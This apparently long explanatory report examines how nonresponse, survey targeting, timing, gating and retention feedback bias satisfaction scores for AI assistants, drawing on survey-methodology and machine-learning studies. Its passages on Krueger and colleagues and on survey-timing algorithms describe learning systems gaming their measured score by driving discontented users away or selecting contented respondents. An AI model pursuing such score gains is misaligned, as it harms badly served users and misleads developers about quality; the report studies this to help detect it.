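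Payment also changes who answers for reasons unrelated to satisfaction. Reviewed stays cost about $606 on average in the coupon group and $639 in the other group, a difference Fradkin and Holtz attribute to the coupon's appeal to guests on a budget. They also found that paid reviews reflected worse experiences than unpaid reviews with the same number of stars, so some paid reviewers may have been generous. A developer that offered free credits for completing a survey would face a similar problem, because credits appeal most to people who want to use the assistant more.

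### How much a response rate reveals

Airbnb's coupon increased the response rate by half, but many of the guests with the worst stays still did not respond. A higher response rate does not guarantee a more accurate result. *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) compiled 59 studies designed to measure the error caused by nonresponse. According to the US National Academies' summary, it found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the size of the error.

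Under the covariance formula, a reminder can raise everyone's response propensity and still increase the bias if it raises endorsers' propensity proportionally more. Suppose a friendly reminder raises version A's response rates from 10 to 30 percent among the remaining endorsers and from 5 to 10 percent among the remaining non-endorsers. The response rate among people asked rises from 8.3 to 23.2 percent, but the survey score rises from 79.4 to 85.3 percent, further from the true 60 percent.

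A survey can also be accurate on one question and badly wrong on another, even though the same people answered both. If heavy users are more likely to answer, the survey will overstate how much time people spend with the assistant. It may still get users' average age right, as long as heavy and light users are about the same age.

Later evidence is more favorable to high response rates. *Against All Odds*, a study of how accurate random samples remain as response rates fall, cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers by Cornesse and Bosnjak, which found that higher response rates are associated with less bias. Even if this tendency is real across many surveys, a developer can't use it to work out how large the error is in its own. In Samsung's data, customers in India, Canada and the United Kingdom rated only 1 to 3 percent of their chats, a far smaller share than in the United States, but gave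 similar scores. A much lower response rate therefore need not produce a visibly different result, though this doesn't prove the scores were equally accurate.

A response rate close to 100 percent limits how far nonresponse can change a survey's result. If 95 percent of the people asked answer a yes-or-no question, the other 5 percent cannot change the result by more than 5 points. If only 2 percent answer, the other 98 percent could change it to almost anything.

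### Thumbs ratings and complaints in the chat

The way a company collects opinions can also determine whether the results lean positive or negative. Surveys that prompt people for an answer often lean positive, as Samsung's probably did and as Google's did when satisfied users answered more often. Thumbs ratings of AI assistants, which users can give without being asked, may lean negative. A user in the middle of a task has little reason to praise an adequate answer, but she may click thumbs-down in annoyance at a bad one.

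In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), Morandi and Viswanathan, two researchers at Cisco, write that users of language models sometimes give feedback because they are delighted but far more often because something broke. They cite one deployed system in which the estimated share of satisfactory interactions was 34 percent based on ratings and 83 percent after correction. For both figures to be right, an unsatisfactory interaction would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to get a rating as a satisfactory one.

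That example comes from an earlier publication describing the same correction method, so it is not independent evidence. In their own experiment, Morandi and Viswanathan took GPT-4's scores for a public set of model responses as the truth, then simulated users who rated bad responses more often than good ones, so it doesn't test how real users behave either. It remains uncertain how strongly real thumbs ratings lean negative, and whether they do so for every product.

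If they do, surveys and click ratings could give opposite results for the same product. Suppose version A's non-endorsers were 9.5 times as likely as its endorsers to click a rating, and each person's click matched her overall view. About 14 percent of the clicks would be positive, compared with 79.4 percent of the survey answers and a true endorsement rate of 60 percent. A developer that combined the two sources could raise its overall score by sending more surveys, without improving the assistant.

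Users also give feedback in the conversation itself, for example by telling the assistant that its answer is wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) sorts such remarks into one positive category and four negative ones: repeating or rephrasing a request, pointing out a mistake and correcting it, pointing out a mistake without correcting it, and asking for clarification. A dissatisfied user has an immediate reason to make these negative remarks, because the next answer may be better, whereas a satisfied user can leave without commenting.

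But counting these remarks as dissatisfaction would exaggerate it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, for example, count it as a correction when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, although the first recipe may have been good. They used a language model to find negative feedback in a public collection of conversations, and a second model classified only 47.9 percent of it as feedback that would apply to anyone who asked the same question. The rest may mostly come from people who had not yet explained what they wanted.

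There is little public data on how many conversations with AI assistants receive explicit feedback. Morandi and Viswanathan put the share at "often below a few percent" but give no measurements to support it. Even less is known about who provides the feedback. If each of 10,000 users has 100 conversations and 2 percent of conversations get a rating, the 20,000 ratings could come from every user rating two conversations or from 200 users rating all of theirs. A developer can use its logs to tell these cases apart. It can also check whether people who give ratings use the assistant more often or for different tasks than people who don't, as Halder and colleagues did for survey respondents in the planning app.

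## Choosing whom to ask, when and how often

The developer chooses which users see a survey before any of them can decide whether to answer it. Few developers survey everyone all the time, since interruptions annoy people and most would not answer anyway. Whom they ask, and when, can change the score a lot even if no users leave or change their minds.

### Predicting who will answer

In response-propensity targeting, an analyst first estimates each person's chance of answering, usually from records of how that person and similar people responded to earlier requests. The analyst then uses those estimates to decide whom to approach and how much effort to devote to each person.

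*Responsive design for household surveys* (Groves and Heeringa, 2006) describes how researchers on the National Survey of Family Growth, which interviewed Americans aged 15 to 44 at home, estimated the odds of getting an interview on the next call. They used staff records of each address and visit, such as whether the building had a locked gate, how often an interviewer had called, and what the householder said at the door. If someone had shown resistance on an earlier visit, the odds fell by about 90 percent, so a household with a 10 percent chance would drop to about 1 percent. Each previous call lowered the odds by another 6 percent, while having reached someone on the last call multiplied them by about four and a half.

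The developer of an AI assistant could build a similar model much more easily, because its logs already record how often each user opens the app, which tasks they finish and how many survey prompts they have dismissed. Google's researchers used such a model to weight answers they had already collected. Targeting means using the model earlier, to decide whom to ask.

### Going after the reluctant or the willing

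A survey manager with these estimates still has to decide whom to pursue. Groves and Heeringa's team mostly pursued people who were likely to respond. Supervisors sent interviewers to the most promising areas, and for the last six weeks the researchers kept only a sample of areas, favoring those with many unfinished cases or high predicted odds of a response. The predictions were good, with 54 percent of eligible people responding in the most promising group of areas and 35 percent in the least promising. Groves and Heeringa say the aim was to get interviews cheaply. But they drew the areas at random with known probabilities, so they could give more weight to people in areas with a lower chance of selection.

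Tourangeau (2021), in *Science and survey management*, objects that pursuing the people who are easiest to survey may make a sample less representative, because it adds more people like those who have already answered. He writes that most later projects have concentrated on the hardest instead. Statisticians call this adaptive survey design when they vary the approach according to what they know about each person, and responsive design when they work in phases and use the results of one to plan the next. In an example from the University of Michigan (2019), researchers send a web survey to people who are very likely to respond, and an interviewer to people who are unlikely to respond and who differ in important ways.

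Both strategies have a basis in the covariance formula. Other things equal, the bias shrinks if the mean propensity rises, which is the aim of pursuing easy cases, or if propensities vary less, which is the aim of pursuing hard ones. Tourangeau also reports a reanalysis of Groves and Peytcheva's 59 studies that correlates each study's average error with its response rate. The correlation ranged from about −0.2 to −0.55 depending on the measure and weighting, so surveys with higher response rates tended to be more accurate, though not reliably.

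A higher response rate doesn't necessarily make a survey more representative. *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem, 2009) compares respondents to a 1998 Dutch survey of living conditions with the full sample, using official registers that covered everyone in it. A second month of interviewing raised the response rate from 47.2 to 59.7 percent, but the extra interviews went disproportionately to groups that were already overrepresented. In the full sample, 12.1 percent of people received a social allowance, compared with 10.5 percent of respondents after one month and 10.4 percent after two. People with a parent born abroad made up 15 percent of the full sample, but their share of respondents fell from 12.9 percent after one month to 12.5 percent after two.

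Extra effort to reach people can help if it changes what they are offered. In 2005 Statistics Netherlands followed up with separate random samples of households that had not taken part in its labor force survey. One sample got a visit from a specially trained interviewer with a strong record, who could offer an incentive. The other got a questionnaire that took one to three minutes, by phone, web or post. Schouten and colleagues report that adding the households reached by visits made the full set of respondents more representative. Adding those who answered the short questionnaire made it less representative, although the questionnaire helped among households with a listed phone number. A developer that responds to a poor sample by cutting its survey to one question may likewise get more answers from the kind of user who already responds.

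### The R-indicator

Schouten and colleagues propose a measure of how evenly people respond, which they call the R-indicator (R for representativeness):

*R* = 1 − 2 × standard deviation of the response propensities

It equals 1 if everyone is equally likely to respond and 0 in the worst case, when half the people are certain to respond and the other half are certain not to.

Suppose a product has equal numbers of heavy and light users, and 60 percent of the heavy users and 20 percent of the light users answer a survey. The mean propensity is 0.4 and every user is 0.2 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.2 and *R* is 0.6. At rates of 6 and 2 percent, which are closer to what surveys inside products get, the standard deviation is 0.02 and *R* is 0.96. The second survey looks almost perfectly representative, but heavy users are still three times as likely to answer and still make up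 three quarters of the respondents.

Because of this, *R* should not be compared across surveys with very different response rates. Schouten and colleagues point out that low response rates leave little room for propensities to vary, and they give a limit on the bias that takes the rate into account. For a yes-or-no question, the bias can be no larger than (1 − *R*) divided by four times the mean propensity, which is 25 percentage points in both versions of the example. The bias would reach that limit if every heavy user endorsed the product and no light user did, because the survey would show 75 percent endorsement when the true figure was 50 percent.

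However, analysts don't know the true propensities and can estimate them only from what they have recorded. Version A's developer has no records that distinguish the two camps, so it would compute an *R* of 1 for a survey whose score is 19 points too high. Schouten and colleagues therefore insist that anyone who reports *R* should also list the variables used to compute it. They add that small samples make *R* too high, because analysts who fit a model to a few people find few significant differences between them.

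### What a product team can do with the same model

Government statisticians lose credibility if their sample is skewed. A product team may instead have targets for the number of answers it collects, or for the score itself, which make it attractive to survey the people who are easiest to get answers from. Even professional survey organizations sometimes do this. NISS's *ITSEW 2012* (2012), the program of a workshop on survey error, lists targeting people who are likely to respond, in order to cut costs, as an existing use of responsive design.

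We can use Version A to compare the two strategies. Of its 1,000 users, 820 stayed. Suppose the developer splits these 820 into a more active half, with 350 endorsers and 60 non-endorsers, and a less active half, with 190 endorsers and 220 non-endorsers. As before, 10 percent of endorsers and 5 percent of non-endorsers answer if asked.

| Who gets the survey | Answers | Endorsement in the survey |
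|---|---|---|
| Everyone who stayed | 68 | 79.4% |
| The more active half | 38 | 92.1% |
| The less active half | 30 | 63.3% |

A team that can send only 410 prompts and wants as many answers as possible will send them to the more active half. The model predicts only who will reply, but in this example those people are also the ones who approve, so the score rises by almost 13 points even if nobody on the team considers satisfaction.

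Using the same information to improve the sample helps much less. Suppose the developer made extra efforts to reach the less active half until they answered at the same rate as the others, and the new answers had the same mix as the old ones. The score would fall only from 79.4 to 77.7 percent, while the true figure among all users is 60 percent. Activity only roughly predicts who endorses the assistant, and equalizing response rates between the two halves doesn't correct for unequal response within each half or for the 180 people who left. The figures are invented, but the small improvement is consistent with Tourangeau's reading of the experiments and simulations on adaptive design. He finds modest gains in representativeness or cost, and says the designs "can also backfire".

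### Prompts after a success, and gating

The timing of a survey also affects who gets asked. *Measuring the Mere Measurement Effect in Non-Experimental Field Settings* (Anderson, Hansen and Tripathi, 2007) gives the example of car manufacturers, which often survey people who have just bought a car. Software companies can time the question more precisely, showing it just after a user has finished a task. The user is in a good mood then, which may color her answer. People for whom the assistant rarely works also have few successes, so they are rarely asked. If 80 percent of version A's remaining endorsers and 40 percent of its remaining non-endorsers have a success during the week of the survey, the score rises from 79.4 to 88.5 percent.

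Gating is a cruder method, and companies use it mainly to raise public ratings. An app first asks users whether they are enjoying it, then sends those who say yes to the app store to leave a rating and those who say no to a private feedback form. With version A's 68 respondents, 54 would go to the store and 14 to the form, and the public would see ratings only from people who had already said they were happy. The developer would still have all 68 answers to the first question, so gating need not mislead it. A developer would mislead itself, though, if it sent its endorsement survey only to people who had recently clicked thumbs-up.

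The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) has sections on buying positive or negative reviews and on suppressing reviews. According to NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024), the suppression section bans groundless legal threats, physical threats, intimidation and certain false accusations. It also bans businesses from hiding bad reviews on their own websites while implying that they show them all. A company that invites only its happy customers to post a review on someone else's site does none of these things. In separate, stricter guidance, the FTC advises marketers not to ask for reviews only from people they expect to be positive.

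The FTC's rule on consumer reviews has little bearing on private surveys. Morgan Lewis' *FTC Issues Final Rule on Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) explains that the rule defines a consumer review as an evaluation published on a site or platform for displaying such evaluations. Answers that a developer keeps for its own use fall outside that definition, however it chose the respondents. If the developer advertised the resulting score, the general law against deceptive advertising could still apply.

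The two big app stores also regulate requests for public ratings. Google tells developers who use its in-app review tool not to ask users opinion questions first, such as whether they like the app, so developers can't use the answers to screen out unhappy users. Apple requires developers to use its own rating prompt, which each user sees at most three times a year. But Apple's design advice is to ask after people have shown that they are engaged, for example by completing a task or a level of a game. This is a sensible way to avoid annoying people, but it also produces the selection described above. Like the FTC's rule, the stores' policies apply only to public ratings, so developers can time their own surveys as they like.

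### Repeated prompts

People who get many surveys become less willing to answer the next one, which researchers call survey fatigue. In *Multiple Surveys of Students and Survey Fatigue* (2004), Stephen Porter, Michael Whitcomb and William Weitzer concluded that giving university students several surveys in one academic year can significantly lower the response to later ones.

Fatigue affects an endorsement score only if it lowers some users' response rates proportionally more than others'. If the response rate among version A's endorsers fell from 10 to 8 percent and the rate among its non-endorsers fell from 5 to 3 percent, the score would rise from 79.4 to 83.7 percent. That pattern is plausible, because someone already irritated with a product has less patience for its pop-ups. The reverse is also plausible, because an app that shows a survey in a random fraction of sessions will interrupt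 its heaviest users most often, and if those are its most satisfied users, they will tire first.

There is little evidence on which of these happens with AI assistants or similar products. In Groves and Heeringa's model, the odds of an interview fall with each extra call. This could be fatigue, but it could equally be sorting, since the people who agree easily have already been interviewed and the reluctant ones are left. POPROX, a research platform that emails personalized selections of Associated Press articles to volunteers, also sends them a short weekly survey, which rotates topics over five weeks and saves time by asking one question on each. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, report "very low engagement" with these surveys and are considering paying people to complete them. They give no response rates and are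 describing the initial deployment, so subscribers may have ignored the surveys from the first week rather than grown tired of them. Higley and colleagues also note that much of the research on survey participation in commercial products is unpublished.

Repeated requests also eventually stop bringing in new kinds of people. In the family growth survey, most of the important estimates stopped moving after 10 to 14 calls. Groves and Heeringa suggest that by then interviewers have met all the usual reasons for agreeing or refusing, and that further calls bring in "more of the same". A stable estimate can still be wrong, because it leaves out the people whom that approach will never persuade. Tourangeau describes a telephone survey about crime in which people who needed six or more calls hardly changed the results. The researchers then cut the interview from 30 minutes to 14 and sent $5 in advance,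 with another $20 on completion. The men who agreed at that point differed from the earlier ones on four of six measures, and had been victims of crime less often. Women showed less sign of a difference. A developer whose score has stopped changing after three reminders might therefore learn more from one phone call or one paid invitation than from a fourth reminder.

### The effect of being surveyed

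Asking people about a product can change what they do next, which psychologists call the mere measurement effect. It matters here because being surveyed may lead some people to stop using the assistant.

In 2002 Utpal Dholakia and Vicki Morwitz published an experiment with customers of a financial services firm. They randomly assigned households to a telephone survey about their satisfaction or to no survey, then followed both groups for a year. According to Anderson and colleagues' summary, the survey made satisfied customers more likely to buy from the firm and dissatisfied customers less likely to. These effects grew for several months, then began to fade. Dholakia and Morwitz found that the survey also affected whether customers left the firm. One weakness is that they compared people who answered the survey with people who were never asked, and those who agree to a survey may already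 be more loyal. The two groups looked similar except that those who answered already held more accounts, which the analysis allowed for.

If a survey makes contented users more likely to stay and discontented users more likely to leave, it changes who can be sampled for the next survey. Suppose asking version A's users raises the share of endorsers who stay from 90 to 92 percent and lowers the share of non-endorsers who stay from 70 to 60 percent. Endorsement among the remaining users would then be 69.7 percent instead of 65.9 percent. A developer could test for this by leaving a random group of users unasked and comparing the share who stay with the share who stay among everyone it asked, including those who didn't answer.

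Most companies have no such group, and then the effect of the survey is hard to separate from the way the company chose its respondents. Anderson and colleagues tried to separate them for a catalog retailer that ran 29 telephone surveys between 1997 and 1999. The retailer called only people who had bought something in the previous 30 to 120 days and nothing in the past 30. Anderson and colleagues distinguish three influences:

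- Targeting bias arises because the company chose recent buyers.
- Response bias arises because some of the people it called agreed to take part and others refused.
- The mere measurement effect is the change in behavior that the survey itself caused.

In a random sample of 19,733 customers, the 970 who had answered a survey bought about 28 percent more often than the rest. A model that ignored both how much customers liked buying from the retailer and who agreed to answer put the effect of the survey at +15 percent. When the researchers accounted for differences in how much customers liked buying from the retailer, the estimate became −17.5 percent. Adding a model of who agreed to answer changed it only slightly, to −17.1 percent. On these figures, the surveyed customers' existing keenness to buy was enough to reverse the sign of the result. Frequent buyers were slightly less likely to agree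 to a survey once the retailer had called them.

The negative effect is less certain. The model treats each customer's liking for the retailer as constant over time. If new customers usually lose interest after a first purchase or two, the estimated effect of the survey could include a decline that would have happened anyway. The estimates fit that explanation, since the fall was 19.3 percent for people who had been customers for less than four months and 3.3 percent for the others. Anderson and colleagues do not settle the reason for this gap.

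Their analysis also shows which records a company needs. The retailer had kept no list of the people who were called and did not answer, but it knew the rule it had used to choose whom to call, and that was enough to estimate the effect for all customers. If a company knows whom it called but not how it chose them, it can draw conclusions only about the people it called. If it knows only who answered, it can't separate the three influences.

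### Selection that nobody intended

Everything described so far began with a person's decision. Somebody at the catalog retailer decided to call recent buyers, and Groves and Heeringa's team decided which areas to keep. Tourangeau also describes surveys that use propensity models to time each contact attempt to suit the person being contacted, so this practice is well documented. In those cases, survey managers set the aim and could see what the model was doing.

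A developer could instead let an algorithm learn when to show a survey. The algorithm would try prompts at different moments and with different users, and gradually favor the combinations that produced the most reward. If the reward were the number of answers, it would favor version A's more active half, for the same reason that the team with 410 prompts did. If the reward were the average score, it would favor contented users directly. Either way, the algorithm could end up selecting users by satisfaction without anyone writing a rule to do so or noticing.

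There seems to be no published case of a survey-timing algorithm learning on its own to select contented users, perhaps because companies rarely publish how they schedule their prompts or because most still use simple rules. But to learn this, an algorithm would need only a reward that rises when contented people answer and some recorded behavior that distinguishes them from other users.

A learned rule would be harder to correct for than the retailer's, which could be stated in one sentence and stayed the same for years. An algorithm's choices can change every week as it learns, so an analyst correcting for them would need a weekly record of every user's chance of being asked. If the algorithm stopped asking some kinds of users altogether, their chance would be zero, and the analyst would have no answers from them to weight more heavily.

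## How optimizing the score can change who remains

A survey-timing algorithm can only select from people who still use the product. An update that makes the product worse for some users will lead some of them to leave. If the developer then uses an endorsement survey to judge the update, many of the people it harmed will have left before they can answer.

### Splitting a change in the score

An endorsement score is an average over groups of respondents. Multiply each group's share of the respondents by the percentage of the group who endorse their use, add up the results, and the total is the score. When the developer changes the product, the score can therefore move for two reasons:

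change in score = sum of (old share × change in endorsement) + sum of (change in share × new endorsement)

The first sum is the experience effect, the change the survey would have shown if the mix of respondents had stayed the same. The second is the composition effect. Demographers use the same kind of split to compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations.

Suppose half of an assistant's respondents are programmers and half are students, and 80 percent of the programmers and 40 percent of the students endorse their use. The score is 60 percent. After an update, endorsement stays at 80 percent among programmers and falls to 30 percent among students, but so many students leave that they make up only a fifth of respondents. The score rises to 70 percent. The experience effect is 0.5 × −10, or −5 points, and the composition effect is 0.3 × 80 − 0.3 × 30, or +15 points.

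The size of each effect depends on the order of the calculation. Applying the change in shares first, at the old endorsement rates, gives a composition effect of 12 points and an experience effect of −2. The total and the signs are the same here, but a developer that reports such a split should say which order it used.

A developer who looks for a composition effect can still underestimate it, because the formula measures only shifts between groups that the developer has recorded. If the most discontented students leave first, endorsement among the remaining students may rise from 40 to 50 percent without any student being happier, and the formula will attribute that rise to experience. In the 1,000-user example, where no record separates the two camps, it would attribute the whole increase to experience.

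### Choosing versions by their average

A team that compares versions by their scores sees only the sum of the experience effect and the composition effect. Suppose that across many versions the two effects are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point for experience and 2 points for composition. Composition's expected share of any gain is then its share of the total variance, 4 / (1 + 4), or 80 percent. If a version scores 5 points higher, on average 1 point comes from better experience and 4 points come from a change in who responds.

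The two effects are probably related, though, since a version that serves a group badly also tends to make its members leave. Suppose the correlation between the effects is −0.6. Then a version that scores 2.6 points higher on average makes experience 0.2 points worse and gains 2.8 points from composition. In this model, picking high-scoring versions harms users on average whenever the correlation is below −0.5, which is minus the ratio of the two standard deviations.

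A team can drive unhappy users away just by keeping the versions that score well, even if nobody on the team wants those users to leave or knows that they are leaving. These standard deviations are invented, and a developer would find the real ones hard to estimate because it would need to know how the people who left feel about the product.

### How a badly served group shrinks

Researchers studied this feedback in other machine-learning products before developers began promising to ask AI users for their considered opinions. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modeled a service that retrains itself each round on the people who currently use it. The size of each group follows a simple rule:

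users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

The share of a group who stay falls as the model's error for that group rises. In the main example, two groups each gain 1,000 newcomers per round, and users leave in proportion to how often the model misclassifies them. At first, one rule works well for both groups. Then chance errors leave one group slightly smaller, so the next round of training slightly favors the other. The model becomes less accurate for the smaller group, which shrinks further. After 500 rounds, hardly any of the data comes from that group.

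Under the retention rule, a group that the model gets wrong half the time levels off at 2,000 users, because 1,000 leave and 1,000 arrive each round. A group that the model never gets wrong also gains 1,000 users each round but loses none, so it would have about 500,000 after 500 rounds. The first group would then make up only 0.4 percent of all users.

Hashimoto and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which a product has one adjustable setting and two groups of users want opposite values of it. The setting could be answer length, with half the users wanting short answers and half wanting long ones. A middle setting serves both groups equally, and a developer minimizing average dissatisfaction would choose it as long as the groups were exactly the same size. But under one plausible retention rule, this balance is unstable. Any small imbalance moves the setting toward the larger group,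 more of the smaller group leaves, and the setting moves again. If dissatisfaction grows in direct proportion to the distance from what a user wants, the best setting jumps to the larger group's preference as soon as that group has one more user than the other.

Hashimoto and colleagues were worried about unfairness to minorities. In *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020) point out that, under Hashimoto and colleagues' model, losing a minority can also improve overall accuracy, because the shrinking group counts for less in the average. Suppose a developer's model starts with a 20 percent error rate for both groups, so each levels off at 5,000 users. The developer then adopts a version with a 5 percent error rate for one group and 50 percent for the other. The groups settle at 20,000 and 2,000 users, and the overall error rate falls from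 20 to 9.1 percent. But newcomers, who are equally likely to come from either group, now face an average error rate of 27.5 percent.

All this depends on dissatisfied people being more likely to leave, and there is some evidence that they are, at least in one AI coding tool. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) scores the sentiment of what users typed to the tool over four weeks and checks whether they returned in the next four. Those who didn't return had been more negative, but the correlation was only 0.15, so sentiment accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in who returned. Most departures from such a tool may have little to do with dissatisfaction. Even a weak link can shift an average if it recurs every month, as in the earlier table of monthly retention.

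Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimization as a remedy. The developer minimizes the worst average error over all populations that differ from the present one by no more than a set distance, rather than the average error over its present users. If the developer can assume that each group makes up at least, say, 20 percent of its users, the method gives a distance large enough that this worst-case error is at least as high as any group's true error. The developer does not need to know what the groups are. In practice, the training procedure ignores people whose error is below a threshold and gives the rest more weight the further their error is above it.

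In simulations of the two-group example, ordinary training usually failed one of the groups after about 300 rounds, while robust training kept its accuracy near 80 percent. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested both methods by asking online workers to retype tweets in African-American English or Standard-American English with an autocomplete program, and collected satisfaction ratings from 1,000 sessions. They estimated that robust training raised median satisfaction in the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the program from 0.7 to 0.85. The other group's figures fell slightly. The researchers asked people whether they would continue and simulated the later rounds from their answers, so the study did not observe anyone leaving or staying.

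In an endorsement survey, the method would give extra weight to the least satisfied respondents, which might stop a developer from neglecting a discontented group that still answers. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that it can't help a group that has almost vanished, because almost nobody is left to give more weight to. Because the method gives most weight to the most extreme answers, a few people who click "very dissatisfied" at random, or to cause trouble, could also have a large influence.

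### Incentives that training hides or reveals

In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, training always minimizes the error on current users, and a group's departure is a side effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* when a learning system would start to exploit such side effects. In their example, a company judges a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict, for instance by driving some users away.

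They distinguish several conditions that people often confuse. An incentive is present if the behavior would improve the measured result. It is revealed if the learning method would discover this given unlimited capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. A system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. It may not do so even after the incentive is revealed, because it lacks the data or because another strategy improves the result more.

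An endorsement score creates an incentive to lose discontented users whenever their departure would raise the score. Training on thumbs ratings of single responses largely keeps this incentive from shaping the assistant, because each rating comes from someone who is still a user and the training never compares the user base before and after. Choosing between versions by a survey three months later can favor a version that drove discontented users away, because by then each version has had time to change who can answer.

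To test this, Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and makes small random changes to their learning settings. A company does something similar by hand when it runs several versions of an assistant, drops the weakest and builds on the strongest.

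They built two deliberately simple tests. In one, a model has to predict two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess is always zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. In the second test, a model can give up half a point now to add a full point to its next reward, although it is trained to maximize only its present reward. Models given standard training did not pursue the future gain in either test. Population-based training kept the same measure of success and changed only the procedure for selecting on it, but models trained this way often sacrificed present performance for the future gain, especially when there were many copies and they were replaced often.

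Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender whose users became more or less loyal depending on how much they liked the top article. The simulated audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Population-based training made predictions more accurate and the narrowing faster. It changed the audience less than ordinary training did among models below 60 percent accuracy, and more above that level. The problem may therefore not appear with a weak optimizer, and a developer can't assume that the same survey will stay safe as training methods improve. The simulation is limited evidence because its designers built in the link between recommendations and loyalty, and it shows only that selection can speed up a shift that would happen anyway.

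They also tried a countermeasure called context swapping, which rotates the models among separate copies of the environment, so that when a model changes its environment in a way that pays off later, a different model gets the benefit. The developer of an assistant might similarly rotate its versions among separate pools of users. If one version drove out unhappy users, another version would then get the higher ratings from those who remained. In the two simple tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training, though in one setup with few copies and frequent replacements it still appeared as much as 20 percent of the time. Swapping did not work well in the news simulation, which is more like a real product.

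### Niche listeners and rival services

In 2026, two groups of researchers worked out in more detail when a product that learns from its users will lose some of them. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues model a service whose potential users prefer either popular or niche items. The service uses each user's record to guess which type of item she prefers. She becomes more likely to return after each correct guess and less likely after each wrong one, and the service keeps learning from whoever turns up.

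When the two kinds are hard to tell apart, the service favors people with popular tastes once their share passes a threshold. Niche users then drift away, and under further conditions they eventually disappear. In one simulation the threshold was only 35 percent, so the service lost its niche users even when they made up half of the potential audience, but kept both groups when niche users made up three quarters. The threshold can also move. In another simulation both groups at first used the service more and more, so a developer that checked early would have seen nothing wrong. Niche users began to leave once the threshold had fallen from 53 percent to just below 50 percent, the actual share of people with popular tastes.

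Shashidhar and colleagues also prove that their service never loses both groups, because a model that learns from its users always does better than guessing for at least one group. A survey will therefore always have a fairly contented group left to answer it.

The researchers compared the model with records of about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform, counting a listener as lost after 30 days without activity. Nearly half of the listeners with mostly niche tastes left, compared with a quarter of those with mostly popular tastes. This difference was observed in real users, but poor recommendations may not have caused it, because people with unusual tastes may differ in other ways, such as how many music services they try. The eventual disappearance of niche users comes from a simulation fitted to the platform's data. Training the model to make errors at equal rates for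 both groups reduced the effect in their experiments, but this requires the developer to know which group each user belongs to.

People who leave one AI assistant can usually go to another. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models this with several competing services, and names language-model services as one such market. In the model, each user has a favorite service, which she chooses with a fixed probability, and otherwise she chooses whichever serves her best. Each service learns only from the people who choose it.

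If users choose their favorite service at least half the time, a service can fall into what Narang and colleagues call the overspecialization trap. It gets better for the people who already use it and worse for everyone else, so fewer of them use it and it never learns to serve them. They prove that in some such markets a service will make almost no errors on its own users and arbitrarily large errors on the population as a whole, even though a model exists that serves the whole population well. A satisfaction survey of that service's users would not reveal the larger errors.

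Specialization can be harmless. If novelists move to an assistant that writes better fiction and programmers stay with one that writes better code, everyone may be better off, and the higher score among programmers reflects a good match. But the score would be the same if the novelists had found nothing better and given up.

As a remedy, Narang and colleagues suggest sending questions to competitors' models and training on the answers. In a test that used US census records to predict whether someone had a job, this raised one overspecialized model's accuracy from about 60 to 78 percent, within about a point of a model trained on everyone. The researchers had invented the users' preferences for this test by grouping people with similar characteristics. A rival's model can supply a plausible answer to a coding question, but a developer can't use it to find out whether the people who left endorse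 their time with the product.

### Counting everyone who is present

New users keep arriving, and a product that treats some of them badly will disappoint them before they leave. If a survey includes them during that time, driving them out might lower the score instead of raising it. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) offers a model that can test this objection.

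In each period, one unit of new users arrives. Each user belongs to a "high" or "low" segment, which is visible to the system, and the system gives each segment recommendations of quality *q*, between 0 and 1. Each user also has a hidden trait, *e*, which is either 1/4 or 3/4, and users with the higher value are more inclined to stay. At the end of each period, a user leaves for good with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*). At first the high segment gets a quality of 0.75 and the low segment 0.25. The parameter *α* sets how often the visible and hidden traits match, and at *α* = 1/4 all four types of user arrive in equal numbers.

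Eventually the system reaches a steady state, in which as many users of each type leave as arrive:

users × (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*) = newcomers

Dividing both sides by (1 − *e*) leaves users × (1 − *q*) on the left. The right-hand side is now newcomers / (1 − *e*), which the recommendation algorithm cannot affect. Adding up all the types gives:

average quality = 1 − *C* / *m*

Here *m* is the number of users, and *C* is the sum of newcomers / (1 − *e*), which equals 8/3 for every value of *α*. Average quality and the number of users must therefore rise and fall together, which Ma proves in a different way. If the survey counts everyone present, no algorithm in this model can raise the survey's long-run average by reducing the number of users.

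Ma focused mainly on tests that end too soon. In one case, a new algorithm raises quality for the low segment from 0.25 to 0.4375 and lowers it for the high segment from 0.75 to about 0.703. Average quality across users rises from 0.625 to 0.637 in a one-period test but falls to 0.611 in the long run. The share of users who leave each period also falls in the test, from 14.1 to 13.6 percent. The number of users stays above its old level for several periods, then drops below it.

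The split explains the reversal. A one-period test measures only the experience effect, here +0.012, because nobody has yet stayed or left because of the change. The composition effect, −0.025, comes later, as low-segment users stay longer and make up more of the total. But the average newcomer gets better recommendations than before, 0.57 instead of 0.50. The composition effect can therefore also lower a version's score because it keeps people whom the old version would have lost. Ma treats the change as a failure because the service ends up with fewer users. That is a reasonable business standard, but it doesn't measure how well the service treats the people who try it.

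### Counting only those who stayed

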